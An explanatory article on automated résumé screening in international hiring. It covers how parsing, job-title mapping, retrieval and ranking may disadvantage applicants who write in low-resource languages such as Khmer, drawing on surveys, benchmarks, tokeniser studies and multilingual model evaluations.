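# Low-resource languages and automated résumé screening in international hiring

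## How hiring software reads applications, and what makes a language low-resource

Automated résumé screening uses software to read, sort and score job applications before a recruiter does, or instead of one. Employers use it mainly because online vacancies attract more applications than their staff can read, often from several countries at once. The software depends on language technology, meaning programs that recognise job titles, translate sentences or estimate whether two passages mean the same thing. These programs work best in English, fairly well in a few dozen other languages and less well in most of the rest, largely because English has far more digital text to train them on. A qualified accountant with a résumé in Khmer, the national language of Cambodia, might therefore rank below an equally qualified one with a résumé in English.

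### How many employers screen with software

Published figures for the use of AI in recruiting range from 1% of companies to half of them. Much of the spread arises because "AI in recruiting" covers more than screening. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 (it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another). It found that 27% of their organisations used AI for recruiting, while 54% had no AI anywhere in HR and no plans to add it in 2026. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI in their HR departments, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Résumé parsing was among the common uses, and in a later summary SHRM (2026) also listed résumé screening and candidate matching. But recruiting includes other tasks too, so the 27% is best taken as an upper limit for AI screening in that sample. In Germany, the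 staffing firm Randstad (2025) and the ifo economic institute found that 70% of companies with AI in recruiting used it to write job advertisements, which doesn't involve ranking applicants.

The lowest and highest estimates of AI use deserve less weight. heise online's *HR professionals remain* reported an undated survey by the German digital association Bitkom, in which 1% of companies used AI to screen application documents. Tech.co's *Study* reported that half of 500 HR executives used AI to match, screen and rank applicants, but Google, which sells AI, was a partner in that research.

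The British *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) covered 155 employers of graduates and school leavers who had received more than 1.8 million applications. Each graduate vacancy attracted an average of 140 applications, up from 38 two decades earlier. Employers widely automated the early stages of hiring, but few used AI there. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (Institute of Student Employers, 2025) distinguishes automation, which applies preset rules, from AI, which learns from data to rank or filter more complex information. The distinction matters less than it sounds for an applicant whose résumé is in another language, because a fixed rule that searches for the word "accountant" fails on a Khmer résumé just as a badly trained model does.

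The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* lists scoring and ranking candidates from CVs and written applications among the early-stage uses of automation. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded that many of these employers were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Because the employers had volunteered, the findings are good evidence that the practice exists but don't reliably show how common it is.

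### One application, stage by stage

Sophea, an invented applicant, is an accountant in Phnom Penh with eight years' experience. She sends a résumé in Khmer to a firm that has advertised for an accountant in English. Hiring products differ, but the research systems compared in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) show the usual parts. TalentCLEF is a public competition in matching résumés to vacancies, and its 2026 matching task covered English and Spanish.

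The first stage, text extraction, converts Sophea's file, perhaps a PDF or a photograph of a printed page, into a plain string of characters. The software has to recognise letter shapes if the file is a scan, and work out the reading order if the page has two columns. Every later stage uses the extracted characters, even if they are scrambled.

A parser then sorts the string into fields for job titles, employers, dates, education and skills. Some newer systems use a large language model (LLM) for this step, which is a model trained on very large amounts of text that can read, translate and score documents when instructed. The team that came second in the same-language part of TalentCLEF used an LLM this way. If the parser does not recognise the Khmer heading for work experience, it can record Sophea's eight years of experience as zero.

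People describe the same job in dozens of ways, so many systems next map each title and skill to an entry in a standard list. Given "senior bookkeeper", for example, this stage passes on the nearest standard entry. A common choice of list is ESCO, the European Union's multilingual list of occupations and skills. *WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026) uses an English version for testing that has 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills. ESCO is available in 28 languages, but not Khmer, so the system must match Sophea's title to an entry in another language or leave it unmapped.

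Retrieval compares the vacancy with all the applications, perhaps 500, and passes on the 50 or so that look most promising. The older method, for which BM25 is the standard formula, scores a résumé by the words it shares with the vacancy and gives rare words more weight. An English advertisement and a Khmer résumé share little beyond "Excel" and the names of a few qualifications, so this method ranks Sophea near the bottom whatever her experience.

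Embeddings can avoid that problem. A language model cuts a text into tokens, often pieces of words, and converts them into a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents the meaning of the whole text. Training adjusts the model until texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. To compare a vacancy with a résumé, software commonly treats their embeddings, *a* and *b*, as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. A model trained on enough Khmer could place Sophea's résumé close to the English vacancy even if the two share no words, but if the model had seen very little Khmer, the placement would be more or less arbitrary.

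Researchers often grade such rankings by mean average precision (MAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when suitable candidates appear nearer the top. If a pool holds two suitable résumés and the software ranks them 1st and 4th, the precision at those two points is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. MAP is the mean of that figure over many vacancies. In a search for freelancers across five languages, De Lange and colleagues measured a MAP of 0.28 for BM25, 0.50 for a general-purpose embedding model and 0.08 for random order. The five languages do not include Khmer, and they note that resources for testing this kind of software remain concentrated in high-resource languages. A related measure, recall at *k*, is the share of all suitable candidates who appear among the first *k* results. It is arguably the more important measure for a retrieval stage, because candidates ranked below position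 *k* are not considered further.

A reranker improves the order of the shortlist. It is often a slower model that processes the vacancy and a résumé together, whereas retrieval compares lists of numbers computed for each in advance. Nine of the 12 TalentCLEF teams with documented systems for this task used reranking. Several of the nine used an LLM to rerank, either by scoring candidates one at a time or by ordering several at once. An LLM can also write the recruiter a short summary of each applicant, which may be all the recruiter reads.

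The employer decides how to use the scores. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a typical case in which high scorers may go forward to an interview, and the system may reject anyone below a set threshold before a human recruiter sees the application.

Later stages usually don't correct an early mistake. If the parser loses Sophea's job title, the mapping stage has nothing to map, and a ranking that relies on mapped titles will treat her as having no relevant occupation. Mistakes at retrieval are the hardest to recover from, because a reranker only reorders the résumés it receives. If Sophea's isn't among the 50 retrieved, it doesn't matter how well the final LLM handles Khmer. Small differences in accuracy also compound across stages. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five stages handles 98% of English résumés and 90%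 of Khmer ones correctly, and that errors at different stages are independent. About 90% of the English résumés would come through intact (0.98⁵), compared with about 59% of the Khmer ones (0.90⁵).

Real systems can reduce the effect by keeping the original text alongside the extracted fields. The second-placed TalentCLEF team combined rankings from the full text, the work history and ESCO links, so that the others could compensate if one failed. But the two best systems also turned résumés into structured descriptions before ranking them. This step probably helps where extraction is reliable, and it makes errors more harmful where extraction is unreliable.

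### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software to build on, regardless of how many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have annotated, such as résumés in which someone has marked every job title. Models can also learn from large amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text.

The best-known attempt to sort languages this way is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It divides languages into six classes, measuring unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets. The table gives its figures, except for the number of languages in class 3, which comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

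| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, German |

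The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many resources it has. Joshi and colleagues compared Somali, which has roughly 18 million native speakers, with Dutch, which has 29 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in the dataset catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 items.

The scheme is now mostly of historical use. Its counts date from 2020, and developers have since trained models on far more than Wikipedia. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes by the amount of text each language has in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Individual placings can also look odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* lists Slovene in class 0, although it is an official EU language and has its own version of ESCO. The broad pattern is more reliable than the class of any one language,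 and the classes measure available data rather than how well today's software handles a language.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The résumé language is the language an application is written in. It need not be the applicant's first language, and it does not establish their nationality or skill in English. The vacancy language is the language of the advertisement or of the recruiter's search. What can go wrong depends on both languages. In Sophea's case, the résumé is in Khmer and the firm's advertisement is in English.

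Suppose the firm opens an office in Phnom Penh and advertises there in Khmer, so the vacancy and the résumés are in the same language. Software that handles Khmer poorly may still garble Sophea's dates or miss her skills, but her competitors' Khmer résumés run the same risk. The likely result is a worse shortlist for the employer and a more arbitrary outcome for everyone, but no built-in advantage for English.

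Comparing Sophea's Khmer résumé with the original English advertisement requires cross-lingual matching, in which the vacancy is in one language and the résumés are in another. She probably also competes in a mixed pool, where résumés in several languages go into one ranking. Good results on cross-lingual matching do not show how software will treat a mixed pool. The best TalentCLEF system did almost as well with English vacancies and Spanish résumés (a MAP of 0.704) as with everything in English (0.712). But the 476 synthetic résumés in the cross-lingual test were all in Spanish. A system could rank them almost perfectly against each other and still place every one below a weaker résumé in English.

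Alternatively, Sophea might pay a translator or use a free online tool to put the résumé into English, or the employer's system might translate every file on arrival. English tools then work on English text, and the risk becomes an error in the translation. If "chief accountant" comes out as "head cashier", every later stage will use the wrong job title even if it works correctly, and a recruiter who sees only the English has no reason to suspect a mistake.

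Finally, Sophea might write her résumé in English herself, as a second language. The file then contains no low-resource language, so parsing and mapping should work about as well as for any other English résumé. The remaining risk is that a scoring model gives her a lower score for unusual phrasing. Evidence about how software handles Khmer therefore can't show how it handles non-native English, or the reverse.

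### The claim in four steps

The worry that hiring software with weak language tools disadvantages speakers of poorly served languages rests on a chain of four claims, though people often state it as one. Each claim needs its own evidence and can be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. Language tools are weaker in low-resource languages. Tests of translation, text comparison and similar tasks can show this without any reference to hiring, though results go out of date quickly as models improve.

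2. Hiring software inherits the weakness. This does not follow automatically. A product may translate well before it ranks, or use a recent LLM that handles the language better than older components did. Showing it takes tests on résumés and vacancies in the languages concerned, and a result for Spanish or German cannot stand in for one on Khmer or Amharic.

3. The errors cost qualified applicants places. A lower score does harm only when it moves someone below a cut-off or too far down a list for anyone to reach. If a recruiter who knows Khmer opens every application, Sophea may lose nothing.

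4. The result is unfair or unlawful. An employer who needs daily written English may have good reason to prefer applicants who show it, and a résumé in English is some evidence of that. The case against the software is stronger where the job does not require the language that the ranking rewards. Unfairness and illegality are also separate findings: the first depends on which comparison between groups one thinks matters, the second on what a particular country's law protects.

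## Why language technology works better in English than in most languages

The first of those four claims was that language tools are weaker in low-resource languages. This weakness has several causes, which tend to occur together. A language with little text online usually also has few labelled datasets and few companies working on it. The causes are still worth separating because some are much easier to fix. Engineers can redesign a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, in months, but nobody can quickly produce a billion web pages in Khmer.

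### Too little text, on too few subjects

A language model learns by predicting the next token across a huge body of text and being adjusted whenever it predicts badly. It picks up a word's meaning from the words around it, so it needs to see the word in many different sentences. The English word "accountant" appears on an enormous number of web pages, but its Khmer equivalent appears on far fewer, and the Khmer term for a specialised title such as "payroll auditor" may hardly appear at all.

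*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measures the imbalance across 30 languages in Common Crawl, a web archive. English accounts for 41% of the archive's pages, German for 6%, Khmer for 0.009% and Fijian for 0.0001%. There are about 4,500 English pages for every Khmer one. Software that identifies languages probably undercounts Khmer and other languages with non-Latin scripts, but not by a factor of thousands. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of the pages, because much of the Philippine web is in English.

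The three researchers, who work for the language-services company RWS, then measured how much meaning survives translation. Each model translated 100 English sentences into another language and, in a separate request, back into English. Three small LLMs compared the results with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, and the main results use the 50 hardest sentences. Across 29 languages, the average score rose with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight line). German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. This doesn't prove that more text causes better translation, but the correlation held both among Indo-European languages and among all the others, so similarity to English probably isn't the whole explanation.

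Maltese scored about 0.74, much higher than its share of the archive would predict. That share is only 0.003%, a third of Khmer's. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official EU language helps, since such languages have carefully translated documents and steady institutional investment. A modest amount of good parallel text (the same content in two languages) can apparently make up for a lot of missing web pages. Subject matter is also important. If most of a language's digital text is scripture and news, a model's training data in that language will include few sentences about audit standards or payroll software.

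### Few labelled examples and few tests

Ordinary text teaches a model a language in general. Many hiring components also need labelled examples of a particular task, which people have to make by hand, though the effort can be worthwhile. *Ibom NLP* (2025) tested how well models sort texts by topic in four languages of Akwa Ibom, a state in southern Nigeria. A fairly small model with extra training on labelled examples did better overall than LLMs given only instructions. Developers can't train a model this way in languages that have no labelled examples for the task.

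Tests of language technology are also scarce in most languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The benchmarks cover 219 languages, but unevenly. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource ones typically have tests for one to three. For the languages with the fewest resources, translation and simple classification make up more than half of all testing, and neither is much like ranking résumés. The Khmer and Burmese scripts, and the Ge'ez script used for Amharic, each appear in only one to three benchmarks. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so a fault in Khmer can go unnoticed through several generations of a model.

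### One sentence, counted in tokens

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the pair that occurs most often in a sample of training text. It merges that pair into a new token, then repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, often 100,000 tokens or more. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Khmer words stay split into several.

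Take the sentence "I am an accountant". It has 18 characters, including spaces, and each takes one byte. A tokeniser with a typical English vocabulary cuts it into four tokens, one per word. In Khmer the sentence is ខ្ញុំជាគណនេយ្យករ, which has three words and 16 characters, counting vowel signs and joining marks separately. Each of these characters takes three bytes, so the sentence takes 48. The token count then depends on how much Khmer the tokeniser's vocabulary contains:

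| Vocabulary | Tokens for the Khmer sentence |
|---|---|
| All three Khmer words | 3 |
| Single Khmer characters only | 16 |
| No Khmer, so one token per byte | 48 |

Commercial tokenisers fall between these cases. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's tokeniser uses 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's use 10 to 13 times as many for Khmer and Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. At those rates, the Khmer sentence would take roughly 8 tokens with Google's tokeniser and about 36 to 46 with the others, compared with 4 in English.

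Counting tokens per character can mislead, because scripts differ in how much meaning they pack into one character. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) avoids this by counting tokens for the same 120 pieces of programming advice in six languages. With the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 2.09 and Yoruba 2.37. With the tokeniser of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, Bengali needed 4.5 times as many and Tamil 6.6. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't explain its figure. Its accents and the dots below some letters probably break words into rare combinations of characters. Speakers checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations, so the ratios for the other languages are less reliable.

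Older tokenisers were worse for low-resource languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared 997 translated sentences and found that Shan, a language spoken mainly in Myanmar, took 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser used by GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the tokeniser of multilingual BERT, an early model for about 100 languages, Shan took less than half as many tokens as English, but probably because much of the text was lost. BERT's tokeniser replaces any word containing a character it lacks with a single marker for "unknown".

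Token inflation raises costs because companies usually charge for LLMs by the token. It also reduces how much text a model can process at once. Roy and colleagues estimate that a 128,000-token limit holds only as much Yoruba text as a 54,000-token limit would hold in English. A screening system with a much lower limit may cut off the end of a long résumé.

It is harder to establish whether token inflation also makes models less accurate. *MoTo* (2026) trained models with a separate tokeniser for each of 21 languages and reported better results across languages with no loss in English, though the models were small, with about a billion parameters. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) also produced shorter token sequences for six low-resource languages, but its early tests of the models' abilities were too noisy to be conclusive. The models first needed more training text in those languages.

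English dominance doesn't fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others for the same text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that token counts still varied widely when each language had its own tokeniser, trained on the same amount of data with the same vocabulary size. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the variation substantially, as did allowing tokens to run across spaces. Token inflation is therefore the most fixable cause of the performance gap, but fixing it would still leave low-resource languages short of training text.

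### Word forms and scripts

English nouns have few forms. The Finnish word for "accountant", *kirjanpitäjä*, has more than a dozen, including *kirjanpitäjänä* ("as an accountant") and *kirjanpitäjälle* ("to an accountant"). Each form is rarer than the English word, so a model has fewer examples from which to learn that they all name the same occupation. An exact keyword search misses most of them. Khmer words hardly change form, but writers don't normally put spaces between them, so software first has to work out where each word begins.

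Sharing a script with English helps, because names, numbers and borrowed words are then written much as they are in English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* found that small languages in Latin script generally needed fewer tokens than those in other scripts. Tamasheq, a Tuareg language of the Sahara, showed the largest drop in tokens when its text was converted from Tifinagh to Latin script.

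Fine points of grammar are hard for models even in languages with plenty of text. Burkert and colleagues asked linguists to write sentences that depended on grammar rules English lacks, then kept those that several models got wrong. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly all the models scored at or below chance in Khmer, but also in Japanese and Polish. One Khmer example used the wrong counting word for clothes. A résumé parser could miss that mistake and still extract every job title correctly, so this kind of weakness in grammar probably matters less in hiring than gaps in vocabulary.

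### Many languages in one model

Most multilingual models store everything they learn in one set of parameters, so training on one language can improve results in another. The small model that did well in *Ibom NLP* had trained on only one of the four Akwa Ibom languages, Efik, and some of what it learned carried over to the others. But the number of parameters is fixed, so each language has less room as developers add more, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Developers also decide how often each language appears during training. If they follow the proportions of the web, most adjustments to the parameters come from English text. If they repeat a small collection of Khmer text too many times, the model starts to memorise it.

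If limited model capacity contributes to the gaps between languages, larger models should have smaller gaps. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on the same school maths problems in 11 languages. The version with 12 billion parameters solved 97% in English and 85% in Swahili, while the version with 27 billion solved 100% and 92%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 8. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the larger model did better in every language and its English score could not go above 100%.

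### Incentives, and the first broad measurement

Companies build first for the customers who pay most. Burkert and colleagues use a grouping in which every major AI lab gives the top ten languages dedicated training and testing. Those ten include Korean and Arabic, even though Czech and Indonesian have more web pages. *MoTo* notes that the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek have extra Chinese words in their vocabularies. Academic research is also uneven. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) counted publications from 2020 to 2024 and found 20 to 70 times fewer on major African languages than on the world's most widely used ones.

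Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, made the first broad attempt to measure the result. They define a language's utility, uₗ, as a tool's performance in that language divided by the best performance possible. If no natural maximum exists, they divide by the best performance in any language. They then weight each language by the demand for the tool, dₗ, and add everything up:

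M = Σ dₗ × uₗ, where dₗ = nₗ^τ / Σ n^τ

nₗ is the number of people who use language l, and the second sum runs over all languages. The exponent τ (tau) sets how much population counts. At τ = 1, a language's weight is proportional to nₗ. At τ = 0, every language counts equally, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1. The global utility, M, would be 1 if the tool worked perfectly in every language and 0 if it worked in none.

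Suppose the world had three languages with these invented figures:

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 million | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| B | 9 million | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Global utility (M) | | | 0.856 | 0.500 |

The tool's average performance looks good when languages are weighted by number of speakers, since most people use language A, but mediocre when they are weighted equally. Improving performance in language C from 0.1 to 0.5 would add 0.004 to the speaker-weighted average and 0.133 to the equally weighted one. A funder who looked only at the speaker-weighted average would therefore have little reason to work on C. Raising each language's share of speakers to the power of 0.5 before weighting gives an average of about 0.75 and leaves C with 7% of the weight.

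Blasi and colleagues applied the formula to six tasks, including translation, question answering and speech synthesis. Most tasks scored much higher when they weighted languages by number of speakers. Speech synthesis had results for more than 630 languages, but in most of them the quality was about half that of the English system. The established tests covered 17 languages for question answering and 15 for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Producing the right form of a word, a more technical task, had results for over 140 languages, and most were very good. Experts had assembled small, careful datasets for this task, which suggests that rich word forms are a manageable obstacle when someone builds the datasets.

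An analysis of research papers helps explain why language technology works better in English. The combined GDP of a language's users predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of users did. Papers that covered more languages also gained no more citations than others, so researchers had little career reason to go beyond English. The performance figures predate today's LLMs and are now mainly of historical interest. The formula is still useful because any claim that AI "works for most people" depends on a choice of τ, even if that choice is unstated.

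### Number of speakers and number of models

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (February 2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues examined which languages development effort has gone to. They collected information on 6,003 languages and counted the models and datasets for each on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They used archived copies of the site to track the counts from December 2020 to December 2025.

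The number of models per language falls steeply down the ranking. Among roughly the first 116 languages, each doubling of rank reduces the number of models to a little over half. Beyond that, each doubling reduces it to less than a third. Nearly all the languages in the first group are official languages of a state or an international body. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four.

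Languages with more speakers tend to have more models, but the relationship is weak. Among languages with at least one model, those with ten times as many speakers tended to have about twice as many models, and differences in population accounted for 30% of the variation. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers. Finnish and several Saami languages also have far more models than expected for their populations, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to European support for minority languages. Personal taste also plays a part. They point out that Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no machine translation.

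The study's readiness index, EQUATE, estimates how feasible it would be to develop AI for each language. It combines 29 features in three groups: existing AI resources, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and social and economic conditions such as education. The weights come from a survey of experts. A separate statistical analysis found that wealth, infrastructure and the existence of a Bible translation helped predict the number of models for a language, even after allowing for existing AI resources. A Bible translation is often one of the few long texts a small language has. The index identifies 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies despite having the conditions for more. The researchers stress that a high score doesn't mean that speakers want the technology.

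Measured by the number of models on Hugging Face, the divide between English and most other languages is widening exponentially, but that number doesn't measure how well the models work. The thousandth English model may be a slight variation on the first and add nothing for English speakers, while a single good multilingual model can improve performance in a hundred languages. The count also leaves out many of the strongest models, because their makers sell access to them without sharing the parameters. The divide in development effort can therefore widen while the gap in performance narrows, and recent test results suggest that both have happened.

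### How large the gap is now

The best models now do almost as well on exam-style questions in the languages that developers usually test as they do in English. The table compares figures for current Claude models from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, with the figures Anthropic gave in October 2025. Each figure is a model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English.

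| Language | Best model, 2025 | Weakest model, 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 72.9 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 64.7 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 46.1 | 98.5 | 87.0 |

The two years' scores aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic has changed tests. Both tests translate questions from MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but the earlier one covers 14 languages and the current one covers 42. The change is unlikely to account for the whole rise in Yoruba scores. The current scores also come from models at their highest effort setting. An employer with thousands of applications to read may prefer a cheap model, and Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four models Anthropic lists, still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English.

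Faulty tests caused part of the gap in older results. When Peter and colleagues first ran their maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, which was surprising for such a well-resourced language. Some problems contained translation errors, and the marking program misread French numbers, which use a decimal comma. After the researchers corrected both faults, the French gap shrank to 1.2 points. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had scores that varied by no more than 2 points across the 11 languages, which included Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. A large gap remained for GPT OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, which solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

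Translated questions have other weaknesses. Uppadhyay and colleagues classified each pairing of a dataset with a language and found that 56% used text translated from English, 36% used text written in the language itself, and the rest were partly adapted. A translated exam covers what English speakers thought worth testing, often in phrasing that a native speaker wouldn't use. The English original may also have been in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score on every translation. Translation quality also varies. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined tests for Icelandic and found clear differences between those that people had written or translated and those that relied on machine translation.

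Results are mixed on tests with more local content. MILU covers culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), close to its 94.0% on the 42-language exam, though an average could hide a weak result in one language. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) asked questions about African cultures in English and in African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, but it lost 13 and 11 points on two other tests of African languages. Open-weight models lost far more, and versions of Qwen were among the worst.

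Translation tests show a larger gap than exams do. In M-GATE, which covers models up to June 2026, models translate text into another language and back. Between the earliest models and the latest, scores rose from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource languages and from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource ones, where the best recent models reached about 0.74. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) used the same method on leading open-weight models. These models scored above 88 out of 100 in high-resource languages and below 50 in low-resource ones, a level the paper describes as unusable.

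The two kinds of test probably disagree because they measure different skills. A model has to understand enough of the question to pick the right answer from a list, but to translate a text into another language and back, it must also write accurately in that language, which is harder. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models had particular trouble translating from English or French into African languages. A résumé usually needs translating in the other direction, into the recruiter's language, so round-trip scores are likely to overstate the problem for hiring. Exam scores may understate it, because exam questions are tidier than résumés and include a list of possible answers.

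Models may still perform far worse in languages that rarely appear in tests. On the topic-sorting task in *Ibom NLP*, GPT-4.1 scored 89% in English and averaged 49% across the four Akwa Ibom languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88% and 68%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but nobody can infer that from their results in Swahili. Khmer is a less extreme case, since a national government, schools and newspapers use it and its share of Common Crawl is about as large as Tagalog's. But it isn't among the 15 languages in Anthropic's table, so an employer who wants to know how well a current Claude model reads Sophea's résumé would have to test the model.

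## How parsers and job-title lists handle résumés in different languages

A model that reads Khmer well helps Sophea only if the rest of the hiring software uses it. Software that parses résumés and maps job titles has traditionally relied on material that people prepare separately for each language, such as labelled résumés, dictionaries of section headings and lists of occupation names. Software that handles a language poorly can therefore make a mistake about a particular applicant quite early in the screening process.

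### How a parser labels a résumé

A typical parser assigns each line of a résumé to a section, such as work experience or education, and labels each word or piece of a word with a type, such as job title, employer or date. If the line "Senior Accountant, Mekong Foods, March 2018 – present" appears under "Work experience", the parser assigns it to that section, then marks "Senior" as the start of a job title, "Accountant" as its continuation, "Mekong" as the start of an employer's name, and so on. Other code joins the marked words into fields and calculates the length of the job from the dates.

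A parser has to identify which section of the résumé each line belongs to, because "Senior Accountant" under "Career objective" is a job the applicant wants rather than one they have held. Missing a heading can therefore affect how the parser classifies every line below it.

Within a line, the parser has to find where each word or phrase begins and ends. This is hard in Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between words, and in German, which joins words together. *Lohnbuchhalterin* means a female payroll accountant, but a dictionary that contains only *Buchhalter* ("accountant") won't match it. Cambodians put the family name first, so a parser that expects English name order may swap Sophea's names, though that shouldn't affect her rank.

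People who write rules for parsing qualifications have to know each country's education system as well as its language. A Belgian résumé in Dutch may list a *Hogeschool*, which literally means "high school" but is a college that awards bachelor's degrees. In *JobHop v2*, Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) extracted career histories from Belgian résumés with explicit rules that count a *Hogeschool* as a bachelor's degree and "Lic." as a master's, and replace *Heden* ("present") with the date of the résumé. The rule for "Lic." suits Belgium but not Portugal, where a *licenciatura* is now a bachelor's-level degree.

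The way a year is written varies by language and country. Khmer has its own digits, so 2018 can appear as ២០១៨. Thai and Ethiopian calendars number years differently, so a Thai résumé may give 2018 as 2561, and an Ethiopian one as 2010 or 2011. Johary and colleagues' software rejects years outside 1950 to 2025, which is sensible in Belgium but would delete the Thai date. The Ethiopian date would pass the check but be read as seven or eight years too early, so if the applicant still held the job, the parser would credit them with that many extra years of experience.

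### Parsers trained on labelled résumés

Before LLMs, developers trained parsers on résumés that people had labelled by hand. The accuracy figures from that period are outdated, but they suggest roughly how much labelled material a parser needs for each language.

Researchers usually grade parsers by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of extracted items that are correct) with recall (R, the share of résumé items that the parser extracts) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If résumés contain 16 job titles and a parser extracts 10, of which 8 are correct, then P is 0.8, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62, or 62 on the 100-point scale used below.

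In *Word Embeddings vs Word Types for Sequence Labeling*, Tosik, Hansen and colleagues (2015) tested parsers using 1,457 German CVs. The best parser scored 96 on personal details, which follow regular patterns, and 84 on work experience. On 25 CVs from outside the original sample, its work experience score fell to 74, mainly because it missed more items. Job titles and company names often contain words that are not in a parser's training data. In a language with few labelled résumés, many more words would be missing from that data.

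Four years later, *Best Practices for Learning Domain-Specific Cross-Lingual Embeddings* (Shakurova, Nyari and colleagues, 2019) tested whether English résumés could make up for missing local ones. The team, from the Dutch parsing-software company Textkernel, had 4,342 labelled résumés in English, 1,947 in German and 2,383 in Dutch. They computed word embeddings for each language separately, then used a bilingual dictionary of about 5,000 words to align the German and Dutch embeddings with the English ones. A parser trained on English could then process German words as if they were English words with similar embeddings.

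When trained only on labelled English CVs, the parser scored 75.8 on job titles and employers in German CVs. Adding 200 German CVs to its training data raised the score to 81.1, while a parser trained on all 1,363 German CVs in the training set, without English data, scored 87.1. In Dutch, a parser trained only on English CVs scored 79.1, compared with 75.1 for one trained only on 200 Dutch CVs. English data helped most when local data was scarcest, and adding it to 500 German CVs raised the score by only 0.2 points.

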